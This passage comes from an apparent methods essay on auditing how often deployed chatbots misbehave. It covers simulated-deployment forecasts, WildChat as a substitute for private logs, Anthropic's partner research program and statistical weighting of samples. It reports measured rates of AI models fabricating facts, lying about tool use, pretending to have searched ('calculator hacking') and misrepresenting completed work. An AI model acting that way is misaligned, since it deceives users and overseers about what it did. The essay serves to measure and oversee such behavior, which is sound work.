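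After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes, and correcting them changed the p-values. One was a programming error that had made the rival forecasts from failure-causing prompts too weak. Correcting it raised the second p-value from 0.006 to 0.047. The other was an error in copying one of GPT-5.2's rates, which had favored the simulation. Correcting it raised the first p-value from 0.20 to 0.66. The team was right to report both corrections, but the second hypothesis no longer has a clean blinded test supporting it.

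The rates for some categories show why the first hypothesis failed. All are per 100,000 replies:

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

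The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would roughly triple. But it predicted large drops in fabricated facts and calculator hacking, and both became more common. (In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something.)

The registered tests score each forecast by how improbable it makes the real outcome. If p is the forecast rate and θ the actual rate, the loss per reply is

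loss = −[θ × log(p) + (1 − θ) × log(1 − p)]

A lower loss is better. For rare behaviors, an estimate that is off by a given factor adds loss roughly in proportion to the actual rate, so common behaviors dominate the average. The 2.5-fold error for fabricated facts therefore added more loss than the 21-fold error for calculator hacking. The result for the first hypothesis is also sensitive to which behaviors are included. Without fabricated facts, the simulation would have had the better average, and without lying about tools it would have done much worse.

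Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates over three releases, on a logarithmic scale. Any forecast that gets the rough order of the categories right will have a high correlation, because some categories are a hundred times as common as others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast that reuses GPT-5.2's rates.

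The simulation was closer than GPT-5.2's rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rate changed by at least 1.5-fold, but in only 3 of the other 9. This comparison has its own selection effect, because assuming no change is wrong by at least 1.5-fold in all 11. An auditor also can't know before the release which categories will change that much. Still, the result suggests that the simulation detects large changes, which usually matter most for a decision about release.

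The third hypothesis concerned misbehavior that nobody had thought to track. In a sample of about 700,000 conversations, a behavior that occurs in 2.86 of every 100,000 replies would produce about 20 cases on average, with a 99.5 percent chance of at least ten. The researchers assumed that their audit would detect any new behavior with ten or more cases, and it detected none. The main evidence for that assumption is one example, calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 and which the same kind of audit would have found before that model's release.

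### Prompts chosen because they caused failures

OpenAI's usual pre-release tests include a set called Challenging Prompts, which consists of real user messages that led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts are good for stress-testing a model, but they are a badly skewed sample of what users ask because OpenAI chose them for the misbehavior they produced.

Williams and colleagues compared how well the simulation and Challenging Prompts predicted whether misbehavior would become more or less common after a release. They pooled three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) and looked at categories of prohibited content whose real rate changed by at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92 percent), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54 percent).

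Results on the selected prompts can mislead. For help with violent wrongdoing, the real rate fell from 35.2 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5 to 19.7 with GPT-5.1, and the simulated rate fell from 26.1 to 14.3. But the share of unsafe replies on Challenging Prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent. A model can get worse on a small set of unusually hard requests while improving on the more ordinary ones that make up most of its traffic.

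The gap between 92 and 54 percent probably overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the 13 cases concern extremism, for which the selected prompts produced no unsafe replies from any model, and each of these ties counted as a wrong prediction. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the selected prompts in 7. If small changes are also included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the selected prompts in 16. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blinded forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation was right in all four and the selected prompts in two.

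It is even harder to estimate a real-world rate from failures on selected prompts. For each category, the researchers used results from three earlier models to fit a line relating the logarithm of the test rate to the logarithm of the real rate. GPT-5.4 gave no unsafe replies on the selected prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, so the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 replies. The real rate was 11.4, and the simulation had predicted 12.0.

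### Where the forecast errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because users' openings changed between the two models or because the simulation differs from the real product. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on openings from its own deployment. Call the misbehavior rate in that test the replay rate. Then

forecast / actual = (forecast / replay) × (replay / actual)

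The first ratio measures the effect of using older openings, and the second measures the effect of the simulated environment. These effects can cancel out, so if older openings halve the rate and the environment doubles it, the forecast will be correct by accident.

Older openings changed no category's rate by more than about 2.5-fold. The environment caused most of the largest errors. The forecast for calculator hacking was about 21 times too low, and the environment must account for at least an eightfold difference. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated simulated replies differently from the real product, and they have since fixed the software.

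This is encouraging for OpenAI, because a company can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. It is less encouraging for outside researchers, who may not have ChatGPT's system prompt, search tool or safety filters when they send openings to a model through the API. They could make environment errors as large as OpenAI's without being able to measure them.

The test also has the coverage gaps described earlier, such as business customers and the API. It can't reveal very rare failures either. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations probably won't appear in a simulation of one million.

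### WildChat as a substitute for private logs

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations. They had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply, then compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with those in real ChatGPT traffic. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they used openings from recent ChatGPT logs. A twofold error means the forecast was either twice or half the real rate. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

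That is better than one might expect from conversations two or three years old. It is good enough to separate common failures from rare ones, but too rough to support a claim that a problem is a third less common in a new model.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), a companion post from OpenAI, covers five models. In 95 percent of cases, the WildChat estimate was within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of about 11. An estimate of 10 per 100,000 would therefore be compatible with a real rate of about 0.9 to 110 per 100,000.

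The paper and the post give different figures for what looks like the same test:

| | Paper | Post |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Categories | 20 | 19 |
| Overall error | 2.44-fold on average | 95% of estimates within 11-fold |
| Average error for misalignment, grader sees the model's reasoning | 2.5-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Average error for misalignment, grader doesn't see it | 3.1-fold | 4.0-fold |

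Sheahan and Carroll attribute the differences to the additional models. The lists of categories also differ slightly, for example because only the post includes biological risks. The overall figures don't conflict, because one is an average and the other is a range that contains nearly all the errors. The last two rows matter to outsiders, who usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Without it, the estimates were only somewhat worse on average, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

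WildChat was least accurate on behaviors connected with AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools. In six such categories, including lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the rest. But these six are among only eight misalignment categories, and the average error across all eight was 3.6-fold, so the two figures must be different kinds of average. A few very large errors probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. It still makes sense that errors were larger in these categories, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and WildChat contains little work with tools. This makes WildChat a poor basis for auditing coding agents.

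It is also unclear how well WildChat works for other companies' models. Its users were talking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI could check the estimates only against its own traffic. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts through 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Anthropic's automated testing tool, Petri, had also assessed 11 of these models, and the two rankings of those 11 were nearly identical (rank correlation 0.97). The agreement is surprising because Petri uses invented scenarios about serious risks. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly measure general quality, such as how often a model makes things up. Neither ranking measures how often the other companies' models misbehave in real use.

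### What the shared grader leaves untested

In both the paper and the post, GPT-5 graded both the simulated replies and the real replies used as the standard. The comparison therefore tests whether a simulation can predict how GPT-5 will grade real traffic, but not whether those grades are correct.

Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 40 of every 100,000 real replies and at the same rate in simulated ones. A grader that catches half of these cases and raises no false alarms will report 20 for each set. The forecast from the simulation will look perfect, although both figures are half the true rate. An outside auditor with a better grader might find 36 in the simulation and appear to be wrong by a factor of 1.8 compared with the company's figure of 20.

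Using the same grader still makes sense for studying the effect of the openings, because differences between two graders would distort the comparison. OpenAI had also validated its graders for earlier safety reports. But a claim about the true rate needs separate evidence, such as human labels for a random sample of both simulated and real replies. Outsiders can collect these labels for WildChat, where they can read everything, but only OpenAI can collect them for its production traffic.

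Sheahan and Carroll note that the judge in the ranking of 15 models, an OpenAI model, might favor OpenAI's models. When they repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, only 5 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. This shows that the ranking doesn't depend on one particular judge, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so the two judges could both favor OpenAI's models.

### Anthropic's partner program

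An outside researcher can also ask a company to run a study on its private logs. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with three groups: a Stanford language technology laboratory, an Oxford laboratory that studies human information processing, and METR. Each group wrote its own questions, and Claude answered them through Anthropic Insights for about 250,000 conversations, so the researchers never saw the conversations.

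The work went through several stages, which Anthropic describes in its appendix:

1. Each group submitted a proposal and a list of questions. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team helped to put the questions into a form that the tool could handle.
2. The tool answered the questions for WildChat conversations, and the researchers made final changes.
3. Anthropic's legal and privacy staff reviewed the questions.
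4. Anthropic ran the study on Claude conversations and checked the resulting clusters before sharing them.
5. The researchers had about 60 days to analyze the results and write a first draft, which Anthropic reviewed.

Anthropic drew the samples, all from consumer accounts in April and May 2026. Stanford and Oxford received results from Claude.ai, and METR received results from Claude Code. METR's sample covered the period around the release of a new Claude model so that METR could compare use before and after the release.

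The agreements limited Anthropic's review to four subjects: users' privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and the accuracy of the research. Anthropic asked for some corrections to how the drafts described the tool. The groups were free to publish conclusions that Anthropic didn't like. Anthropic's Societal Impacts team made the final decision on what data to share, and it withheld or edited a small fraction of the clusters. Anthropic also published the exact results the groups received, so other researchers can check the conclusions against the counts.

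Anthropic reports early findings from the Stanford group and METR. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations, people handed over consequential tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such work for themselves. METR compared how long tasks took with different Claude models to Claude's estimates of how long they would take without AI. Its preliminary results suggest that newer models save more time.

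METR also checked Claude's estimates against known completion times from an earlier study of software developers, and the two were correlated. This is a useful test, but a correlation can be high even if every estimate is twice the true time. Such an error would greatly exaggerate the time saved but would affect comparisons between models less.

### Why questions tested on WildChat could mislead

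Some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's less casual traffic. Anthropic's researchers refine a question over several weeks by looking at the results and changing the wording. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude traffic because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review.

A question's error rates depend on the conversations it is asked about. In an invented example, Claude judges whether the user in a conversation is frustrated. It correctly identifies 90 percent of frustrated users in any kind of conversation. It wrongly reports frustration in 2 percent of casual chats with calm users, but in 15 percent of coding conversations with calm users, because error messages and terse requests look like complaints.

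| | Test data | Company traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Share of coding conversations | 10% | 60% |
| Users who are really frustrated | 5% | 5% |
| Users whom Claude reports as frustrated | 7.6% | 13.8% |

The researchers would see a fairly small error in the test and might accept the question, but using it on the company's traffic would give a rate almost three times the true one. They couldn't discover this from the totals, and might conclude that Claude users are unusually frustrated.

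Researchers could partly remedy this by choosing test conversations that more closely resemble the company's traffic. If Anthropic published the rough share of each task in its sample, they could test a question separately on coding, writing and personal advice and compare the accuracy. This wouldn't help with tasks that hardly appear in WildChat, such as long sessions with a coding agent.

### How independent company-run access is

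Programs like Anthropic's give outsiders data they can't get elsewhere. The conversations are recent and come from ordinary use of the product, including the agent sessions that WildChat lacks. OpenAI's results support the value of such data, since recent production conversations gave better estimates than WildChat. Privacy is a good reason not to simply hand over the transcripts. Anthropic also had a group at Imperial College London spend two weeks trying to identify users from the published results. They identified nobody, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project.

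The argument against calling these audits independent is that Anthropic controlled so much of the process. It chose partners it already knew and trusted, drew the samples, excluded business customers, built the tool and paid for the runs. Its model labeled the conversations, even when the question was about that model's own behavior. The researchers could interpret the results freely, but they couldn't confirm that the sample was random or that a label was correct. The right to review confidential information could also become a problem if a company interpreted it broadly.

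Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it used this control to improve its image, and it released most of the clusters that described misuse. The arrangement seems adequate for studies of how people work with AI, where Anthropic has less at stake in the answer. It is weaker for a question such as how often Claude deceives its users. A low rate would benefit Anthropic, and outsiders would have to trust Anthropic's sample and Claude's labels to believe it.

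A company could fairly easily improve some of this without releasing transcripts. An outside group could supply the random numbers that select the conversations and check the sampling code. The company could run another developer's grader on its servers alongside its own and publish how often the two disagree. A person reading the conversations is the hardest part to replace, so the company could let a few outside reviewers read a small random sample under the same restrictions as its safety staff. Those reviewers could then estimate the error rates of the company's grader on the traffic that the audit describes.

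## Weighting the sample to match the population

Whoever collects the conversations, some groups usually make up too large a share of the sample and others too small a share. If every group has at least some conversations in the sample, an auditor can correct the balance with weights. A weight is the number by which the auditor multiplies a sampled conversation so that the sample matches the population. With w for a conversation's weight, and y equal to 1 if the conversation shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't, the estimate is

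weighted rate = Σ(w × y) / Σw

Methods for finding the weights differ in what the auditor must know about the population and what the auditor must assume.

### Design weights

An auditor who draws the sample knows each conversation's chance of selection, π. The design weight is one over that chance:

w = 1 / π

Suppose a company samples one in 1,000 English conversations and one in 50 Swahili conversations so that it has enough of both. Each sampled English conversation then stands for 1,000 conversations, and each Swahili one stands for 50.

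Design weights would also suit Hicke and Tomlinson's sample of about 1,000 Bing Copilot conversations a day. Weighting each conversation by that day's traffic divided by 1,000 would make the sample represent the average conversation. Similarly, an auditor who draws replies at random and keeps one per conversation can weight each conversation by one over its number of replies, which roughly cancels the greater chance of drawing from long conversations.

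The method requires every conversation in the target population to have a known, nonzero chance of being selected. It needs no assumptions about who uses the model or how the model behaves, so it is the safest of the methods. But it corrects only for the auditor's own sampling choices, not for users opting out or deleting their conversations.

### Post-stratification and Kish's formula

Sometimes the auditor doesn't know each conversation's chance of being in the data but does know the make-up of the population. Post-stratification divides both the sample and the population into groups, called cells, and gives every conversation in a cell the same weight:

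w = cell's share of the population / cell's share of the sample

In this invented example, an auditor has 10,000 conversations, most of them from free accounts, while the company's traffic is half free and half paid:

| | Free | Paid |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations in the sample | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of the sample | 80% | 20% |
| Share of traffic | 50% | 50% |
| Rate of misbehavior | 2% | 6% |
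| Weight | 0.625 | 2.5 |

The sample contains 160 cases from free accounts and 120 from paid ones, so the raw rate is 280 out of 10,000, or 2.8 percent. With weights, the free cases count as 0.625 × 160 = 100 and the paid cases as 2.5 × 120 = 300. The weighted rate is 400 out of 10,000, or 4.0 percent.

The correction costs some precision, because the estimate now depends heavily on only 2,000 paid conversations. The statistician Leslie Kish's formula gives the effective sample size after weighting:

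effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights add up to 10,000, and their squares add up to 8,000 × 0.625² + 2,000 × 2.5² = 15,625. The effective sample size is therefore 10,000² / 15,625 = 6,400. The design effect is the actual sample size divided by the effective size, here about 1.56.

Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023) explain in their guide to *balance*, a weighting tool from Meta, that Kish's formula assumes the weights are unrelated to the behavior. In the example they are related, because paid conversations have both the larger weight and the higher rate. Kish's effective size of 6,400 implies a margin of ±0.48 percentage points. Calculating the sampling error separately for each tier gives ±0.54 points, which corresponds to an effective size of about 5,000. Both margins are small compared with the 1.2 points of bias the weights removed. If both tiers had the same rate, weighting would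 reduce precision without correcting any bias.

An auditor who knows each group's share of the population before sampling can avoid most of this loss. Jerzy Neyman showed in 1934 that, if every conversation costs the same to grade, the best sample size for each group is proportional to that share times the group's standard deviation. Here that would mean sampling about 3,700 free and 6,300 paid conversations, with a margin of ±0.37 points.

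Post-stratification assumes that within each cell, the audited behavior occurs at the same rate in sampled and unsampled conversations, apart from chance. Statisticians call this "missing at random". In the example, paid users may be less likely than free users to appear in the data, but the paid users who do appear must behave like those who don't, and the model must treat both groups of paid users alike.

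### Raking

Post-stratification by tier and language requires the population share of every combination, such as paid conversations in Hindi. An auditor may know only the totals for each tier and each language, which statisticians call margins. Raking adjusts the weights to match one set of margins, then another, and repeats the process until all of them fit:

new weight = old weight × (target share of the group / current weighted share of the group)

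Suppose the sample from the tier example also has too much English. The auditor knows that traffic is half free and half paid, and that 60 percent of it is in English. The table shows the weighted number of conversations in each cell:

| | Sample | After matching tiers | After matching languages | After repeating until both fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, English | 5,600 | 3,500 | 2,800 | 2,679 |
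| Free, other | 2,400 | 1,500 | 2,400 | 2,321 |
| Paid, English | 1,600 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 3,321 |
| Paid, other | 400 | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,679 |

Matching the languages raises the free tier's share to 52 percent, so the auditor has to adjust the tiers again. The corrections soon become negligible.

Both margins now match the population, but the shares of the combinations may not, because raking keeps the relationship between tier and language found in the sample. If paid conversations in other languages make up 10 percent of traffic, the raked sample, at 16.8 percent, has too many of them. If the model misbehaves in 12 percent of those conversations and 2 percent of all others, the raked estimate would be about 3.7 percent, while the true rate would be 3.0 percent. Sarig and colleagues advise against relying on raked weights for a subgroup if the shares of the combinations are available.

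Raking therefore assumes either that the variables are related in the sample as they are in the population, or that this relationship doesn't matter for the behavior. The relationship doesn't matter when, for example, paying adds the same number of percentage points to the rate in every language.

### Inverse probability weighting

Cells become impractical when inclusion depends on many things at once, such as a user's country, account age and number of active days. Inverse probability weighting uses a statistical model to estimate p(x), the chance that a conversation with features x is in the data, and then treats this estimate like a known chance of selection:

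w = 1 / p(x)

Logistic regression is a common way to estimate p, the probability of being included in the sample. It sets log(p / (1 − p)) equal to a linear function of the features. For example, a company could use account records to estimate how likely each user is to let it study their conversations. If the estimate is 80 percent for one user and 25 percent for another, their conversations get weights of 1/0.8 = 1.25 and 1/0.25 = 4.

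An outsider has no list of the people who stayed out of the data. *Doubly Robust Inference with Non-probability Survey Samples* (Chen, Li and Wu, 2018) estimates the chance of inclusion using a second sample drawn at random from the population. The paper applies the method to an opt-in survey, with two large US government surveys as the reference. An auditor with donated chat histories could do the same with a random survey that asks people how they use chatbots. The survey would need to measure only the features that predict who donates, not the model's misbehavior.

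The method assumes that the features capture everything that affects both inclusion and the behavior, that every conversation has some chance of inclusion, and that the model of inclusion is accurate. Very small estimated chances produce huge weights. A conversation with an estimated 0.1 percent chance of inclusion would get a weight of 1,000 and could dominate the result. Analysts often cap such weights, which adds a little bias but reduces the margin of error.

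A second model can provide some protection against mistakes in the first. It predicts the behavior from the same features, and the estimate combines the two:

estimate = average prediction in the population + weighted average of (actual − predicted) in the sample

This is called a doubly robust estimate. It has the same structure as prediction-powered inference, but with the features in place of the grader. *Deep Neural Networks for Doubly Robust Estimation with Nonprobability Survey Samples* (2026) explains that as the samples grow, the estimate approaches the true value if either model is correct. This is not guaranteed if both are wrong.

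Both models fail when the behavior itself affects inclusion, as when users publish a conversation because the chatbot made a funny mistake. Two conversations can then have the same topic, length and tier but very different chances of publication. *Statistical Inference with Nonignorable Non-Probability Survey Samples* (2024) addresses this case by making the chance of inclusion depend on the outcome as well as on the features. Nobody has seen the outcomes of the excluded cases, so the data alone may not determine how strong this dependence is, and the auditor has to make further assumptions about it.

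### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

With three tiers, 20 languages and 50 topics, there are 3,000 cells. A sample of 10,000 conversations would have about three per cell on average and none in many of them, too few for ordinary post-stratification. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, first estimates a rate for every cell with a model that lets cells borrow information from one another. It then averages these rates using the population counts:

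estimate = Σ(N × θ) / ΣN

Here N is the number of conversations in a cell of the population, and θ is the model's estimate of that cell's rate. In a simplified version of the model,

θ = λ × (rate observed in the cell) + (1 − λ) × (rate expected from similar cells)

λ = n / (n + k)

where n is the number of sampled conversations in the cell. The constant k is the variance of single conversations within a cell divided by the variance of true rates between similar cells.

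Suppose a cell has two cases in ten conversations, and the rate expected from similar cells is 4 percent. If true rates typically differ by 2 points between such cells, k is 0.0384 / 0.0004 = 96, and λ is about 0.09. The estimate is 5.5 percent, much closer to the expected 4 percent than to the observed 20. With 5,000 conversations in the cell, λ would be 0.98 and the estimate would almost equal the observed rate.

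Besides the missing-at-random assumption, MRP assumes that its regression model correctly identifies which cells are similar. If an AI model misbehaves mainly on legal questions in Portuguese, and the sample has few of those, the estimate for that cell will be too close to the estimates for other legal questions and other Portuguese conversations.

The population counts also have to suit the quantity being estimated. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates how common AI-written text is in each cell of a sample of web pages, then weights the cells in two ways. Weighting by the number of pages gives the share of pages that contain such text. Weighting by PageRank, a measure of how prominent a website is, approximates how much AI-written text a person browsing at random would see. An auditor of chatbots could likewise weight by the number of conversations to estimate a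 rate per conversation, or by the number of users to estimate an average over users.

MRP needs a separate model for each behavior. That is reasonable for an audit of one harm but cumbersome for a study of hundreds of values, where a single set of weights can be used for every estimate.

### Anthropic's sample of 20 languages

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (July 2026) used a sample deliberately different from ordinary traffic. It included 309,815 Claude.ai conversations in which users gave Claude a subjective task, drawn equally from three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages, with about 5,000 conversations for each pairing of model and language. The conversations came from two weeks in May 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*.

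Claude labeled which of 339 values were present in each conversation, and the researchers reduced these labels to four axes, including one from warmth to rigor and another from deference to caution. Sonnet 4.6 was the warmest model, at 0.17 standard deviations toward warmth. Opus 4.7 was the most cautious, at 0.24 standard deviations toward caution. Claude was warmest in Hindi and Arabic and most rigorous in English and Russian.

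Equal samples suit these comparisons well. With 5,000 conversations, the average position for a pairing has a margin of about ±0.03 standard deviations, which is small enough to detect differences of the size Anthropic found. In a simple random sample of the same total size, a language with 0.5 percent of the traffic would have about 500 conversations per model and a margin of ±0.09.

The same design makes the unweighted averages a poor description of what users encounter. English makes up one twentieth of the sample but probably a much larger share of Claude's traffic. Suppose a model leans 0.2 standard deviations toward rigor in English and an average of 0.1 toward warmth in the other 19 languages. Its average is 0.085 toward warmth in a sample where every language has an equal share. If English makes up half of the traffic, its average across real conversations is 0.05 toward rigor.

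Anthropic's article describes averaging all of a model's conversations and doesn't mention weighting them by each language's share of traffic. Anthropic knows the shares, so weighting would be simple. If English had half the traffic and the other languages split the rest evenly, Kish's formula would give an effective sample size of about 59,000, which is still ample.

The language mix can affect the comparison between models too. If Opus 4.7 is more rigorous than Sonnet 4.6 mainly in English, an average over 20 equally weighted languages understates the gap that users of the two models experience. The mix also affects each language's position, because Anthropic measures positions from the average of the whole sample. English "leans toward rigor" relative to a sample that is 95 percent non-English. Giving English its real share would move that average toward rigor and make the other languages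 all appear somewhat warmer, but their order would stay the same.

### Adjusting for what users say

Anthropic also controlled for each conversation's task, topic and user-expressed values, to separate Claude's behavior from differences in what people asked. This helps show whether Claude treats similar requests differently in Hindi and Russian. It doesn't show what a typical Hindi speaker encounters, since that depends on what Hindi speakers ask for.

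The adjustment for users' values can also introduce bias, because users react to the model. In this invented example, two models respond to users in the same way but differ in how many users express warmth:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| User expresses warmth | 600 | 300 |
| Model expresses warmth if the user does | 70% | 70% |
| Model expresses warmth if the user doesn't | 20% | 20% |
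| Model expresses warmth overall | 50% | 35% |

Adjusting for the user's warmth eliminates the 15-point difference. That is correct if friendlier people choose model A. But suppose the two models have identical users, and more of them respond warmly to A because it ends its first reply with a friendly question. Then A causes the whole difference, and the adjustment wrongly removes it.

Adjustment can even create a difference between models that behave identically toward the same person. If a blunt first reply discourages all but the friendliest users from expressing warmth, the "warm" users of a blunt model will be friendlier to begin with than those of a gentle one, so comparing the two groups compares different kinds of people. The same collider problem arises when a filter depends on the model's reply.

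Adjusting only for what the user wrote before the model's first reply would avoid both problems, because the model can't have influenced that text. Anthropic describes labeling the values that users expressed in each conversation, without separating the first message from later ones. The size of any resulting bias is unknown, but it is probably small for task and topic, which the opening request largely determines, and more of a concern for values such as warmth and politeness, which people tend to return. Anthropic could check by repeating the analysis with labels from first messages only.

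### What weights can't correct

Weighting can't make a sample represent a group that has no conversations in it. Sarig and colleagues give the example of a survey meant to cover North America that includes only people in the United States. Researchers can't make the American answers represent Canadians, however much they know about Canada's population. Huang and colleagues' sample has the same limitation because it contains no enterprise conversations. Giving the Pro conversations more weight would produce an estimate for a population with more Pro users. To call this an estimate for enterprise users, an auditor would have to assume that Claude behaves the same way for Pro and enterprise users.

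Weighting also doesn't correct for a sample that over-represents some conversations within a cell. In the tier example, suppose half of all paid conversations come from heavy users and have a misbehavior rate of 10 percent, while the other half come from light users and have a rate of 2 percent. The true paid rate is 6 percent. If heavy users supply three quarters of the sampled paid conversations, the sample's paid rate is 8 percent, and the weighted estimate for all traffic is 5.0 percent instead of the true 4.0 percent. Splitting the paid cell into heavy and light users would fix this, but only if the auditor knows how much of the paid traffic comes from heavy users.

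Weighting also doesn't correct wrong labels. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) points out that the usual methods for making such surveys more representative assume accurate answers. In Anthropic's language study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels. The Decoder reports that Anthropic tested for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but couldn't rule it out. If the grader mistakes ordinary Hindi politeness for warmth, that error remains in the overall estimate even when Hindi is weighted to its correct share of traffic.

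### How much bias weighting removes in practice

Opt-in surveys offer the best evidence on how well weighting works, because researchers can compare the results with official figures. Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, analyzed more than 30,000 interviews from three companies that recruit volunteers online. They compared the answers to 24 questions with benchmarks from high-quality surveys, mostly by the US government. They then tried raking, a version of inverse probability weighting, and matching, which keeps the volunteers who most resemble a representative sample:

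| Adjustment | Average error |
|---|---|
| None | 8.4 points |
| Age, sex, race, education and region | 7.6 points |
| Those plus political variables, best method | 6.0 points |

The best method removed about 30 percent of the error. The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of method, since no method beat simple raking by more than about 0.3 points. The political variables, which included party and voter registration, helped most with related questions. The average error on questions about voting and contacting officials fell from 22.3 to 10.6 points. Adding the political variables made the results slightly worse for questions about personal finances.

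Larger samples did little to reduce bias. When Mercer and colleagues raked on the full set of variables, increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 interviews cut the average margin of error from ±1.8 points to ±0.5 points, but the average bias stayed at 6.3 points.

Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels* compares three opt-in samples from 2021 with three panels recruited from random samples of home addresses. All six had about 5,000 respondents and received the same weighting. The opt-in samples differed from 28 benchmarks by an average of 5.8 percentage points, and the panels by 2.6. The opt-in error was especially large among adults under 30 (11.2 points) and Hispanic adults (10.8).

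Much of this error probably came from careless or untruthful answers, which weighting can't correct, rather than from unrepresentative samples. On average, 8 percent of the people in the opt-in samples answered "yes" to at least 10 of 16 unrelated questions, compared with 1 to 2 percent in the panels. Pew suspects that many of these respondents made little effort to answer truthfully. But the randomly recruited panels overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points, even after weighting for volunteering and voter registration, while two of the opt-in samples came within a point of the official figure.

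The effect of weighting also varies between surveys. In a test that Google published in 2019, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Google Surveys*, weighting reduced the error by 10 percent for Google's own survey product and by 24 percent for Pew's samples.

These figures don't transfer directly to conversation logs. A company may do better than the surveys did because it can weight on detailed usage records, such as topic, language, tier and conversation length, which are closely related to how a model behaves. Outsiders will often do worse. Sen and colleagues note that researchers usually reweight by people's social and demographic attributes, and can't always link online traces to a lasting account. A public collection may reveal a conversation's language and topic but not the user's age or how often they use a chatbot. The survey results suggest that an auditor should look for variables that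 predict both inclusion in the sample and the behavior before trying a more elaborate method.

### Where the population shares come from

Every method except design weighting needs outside information about the population. The best source is the company's own count of conversations by tier, language and product, because it covers all traffic and uses the right unit, but outsiders can rarely get it. Anthropic's published results from its 2026 partner program cover only consumer accounts, so they can't be used to estimate how much traffic comes from businesses. An outsider could still use the published task shares to reweight a public collection such as WildChat, though only to match consumer traffic in April and May 2026.

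Surveys can estimate how many users pay for an AI assistant. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Of the Claude users, 34 percent had a paid plan; 23 percent paid personally and 11 percent had a plan through work or school. The share with a paid plan was 32 percent for ChatGPT users and 18 percent for Gemini users. Zou, who works for the company Profound, recruited the respondents through an opt-in service, so the selection problems that Pew found could affect these figures.

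They are also shares of users, not conversations. If 34 percent of users pay and each has three times as many conversations as a free user, paying users supply (0.34 × 3) / (0.34 × 3 + 0.66), or about 61 percent of conversations. Using 34 percent to weight conversations would badly underrepresent paying users.

Zou weighted respondents to match AI users rather than all adults, the usual target for surveys, because AI users are younger and better educated than adults in general. To estimate the number of AI users in each age and education group, Zou multiplied the number of adults in the group by the share who use AI, taken from Pew's surveys. For example, if a group makes up 20 percent of adults and 60 percent of its members use AI, compared with 30 percent of everyone else, it makes up a third of AI users. Weighting by age and education alone left an effective sample of about 1,800, and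 adding industry reduced it to about 1,300.

Random-sample surveys are a better source than opt-in ones, and their published results are open to anyone. These surveys can show who uses chatbots, and adding questions about paid plans and frequency of use would make them more useful for audits. But people may not remember how many conversations they had last week.

Members of metered browsing panels install software that records the web pages they visit, so the data don't depend on self-reports. *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2025) uses a month of purchased records for 900 American adults from a panel recruited through random home addresses. About 13 percent of them, or roughly 117 people, visited the website of an AI tool in March 2025. A group that small can estimate a share, such as the proportion of AI users who are under 30,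 only to within about 9 percentage points. The data also miss mobile apps, most work devices and anything behind a login, so they can't show which tier people use or what they ask.

| Source | What it can supply | Main gaps | Can outsiders get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company totals | Conversations by tier, product, language and week | None for that company's own traffic | Only what the company releases |
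| Random surveys of AI use | Users by age, education and possibly paid plan | Number of conversations; what people won't admit | Yes, from published results or by paying for a survey |
| Metered browsing panels | Visits to chatbot websites over time | Apps, work devices, tiers and content | Yes, by buying access |

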